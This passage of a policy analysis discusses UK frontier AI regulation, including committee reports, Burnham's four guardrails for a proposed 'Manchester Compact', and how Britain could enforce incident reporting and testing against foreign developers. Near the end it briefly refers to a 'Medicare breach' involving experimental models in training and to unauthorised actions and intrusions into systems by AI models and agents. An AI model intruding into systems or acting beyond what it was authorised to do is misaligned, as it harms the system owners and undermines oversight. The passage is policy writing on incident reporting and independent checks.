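In January 2025 the government said that AI needed specific legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that by October the consultation had been reported as delayed. The witness also expected the bill to be very narrow, because ministers had said that it would concern "tomorrow's models, not today's".

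When the Joint Committee called for a much broader bill in September 2026, a government spokesperson replied that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. This is a reasonable defence of the government's research, but it doesn't address the committee's complaint, because the institute, AISI, cannot enforce anything. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing growing risks too late (reported in Turkish in TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*). The 14 November deadline for a full reply passed without commitments.

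On 30 November Burnham set out four "guardrails":

- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham is asking other countries to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, a year after his announcement. Downing Street did not announce a frontier AI bill alongside the guardrails, but Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

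The guardrails on incidents and independent checks closely match two of the gaps the Business Committee identified, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to legislate at home first. An international agreement would cover more companies and spare them conflicting rules, but the Business Committee warned that negotiations must not delay British safeguards. Australia's government did not wait for an agreement before announcing plans on 10 November for compulsory independent evaluation, prompt incident reporting and a new AI safety regulator. The British government would normally reply to *Guardrails for growth* in January 2027.

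Backbenchers have also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

### Developers based abroad

Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes these companies as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. This is too pessimistic about companies with British customers, because Parliament can regulate what a foreign company does in the UK market, as it has in data protection and online safety law. The ICO obtained commitments from American developers and DeepSeek. Another developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

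Making a company obey is difficult, as Ofcom has found with its unpaid fines. A large developer with offices, staff and bank accounts in Britain is easier to pursue, but it can also leave. If the UK provided 4% of a company's revenue, a fine of 10% of its worldwide revenue would equal two and a half years of British sales. The company would pay for a modest amount of testing to avoid that fine, but it might leave Britain if complying meant redesigning its main product.

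Regulators can demand monitoring more easily than they can demand changes to a model. Meta told the Joint Committee that it does not build separate models for different countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. If Britain ordered a change to the model, Meta might therefore have to make it worldwide. But Meta could send the ICO a monthly count of unauthorised actions by British users' agents without changing the model.

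A duty that covered only products on sale in Britain would miss cases like the Medicare breach, which involved experimental models in training. Parliament could instead require any developer with British customers to report intrusions into British systems by any of its models, released or not. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in the UK, so a regulator would have some means of enforcing the duty against it. The regulator would have almost no means of enforcing it against a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights and has no British business.

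Access to unreleased models is the hardest to compel because developers build them abroad and no British customer is using them yet. The Australian committee suggests that laboratories training models offshore could satisfy its evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Britain could similarly accept American test results, but it would need to know what the testers had looked for. UA.News reports that the committee also wants Australia's signals intelligence agency to get early access to frontier models as a condition of training them there. Britain could set such a condition, but that would give developers a reason to train elsewhere.

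British law also cannot override an American order. June's restrictions on Anthropic make it plausible that Washington would forbid an American company to share an unreleased model with British testers. If Parliament had required the company to hand the model over, the company would have to break either British or American law. Britain might then fine it for obeying its own government, and ministers would have to negotiate with Washington to get the model.
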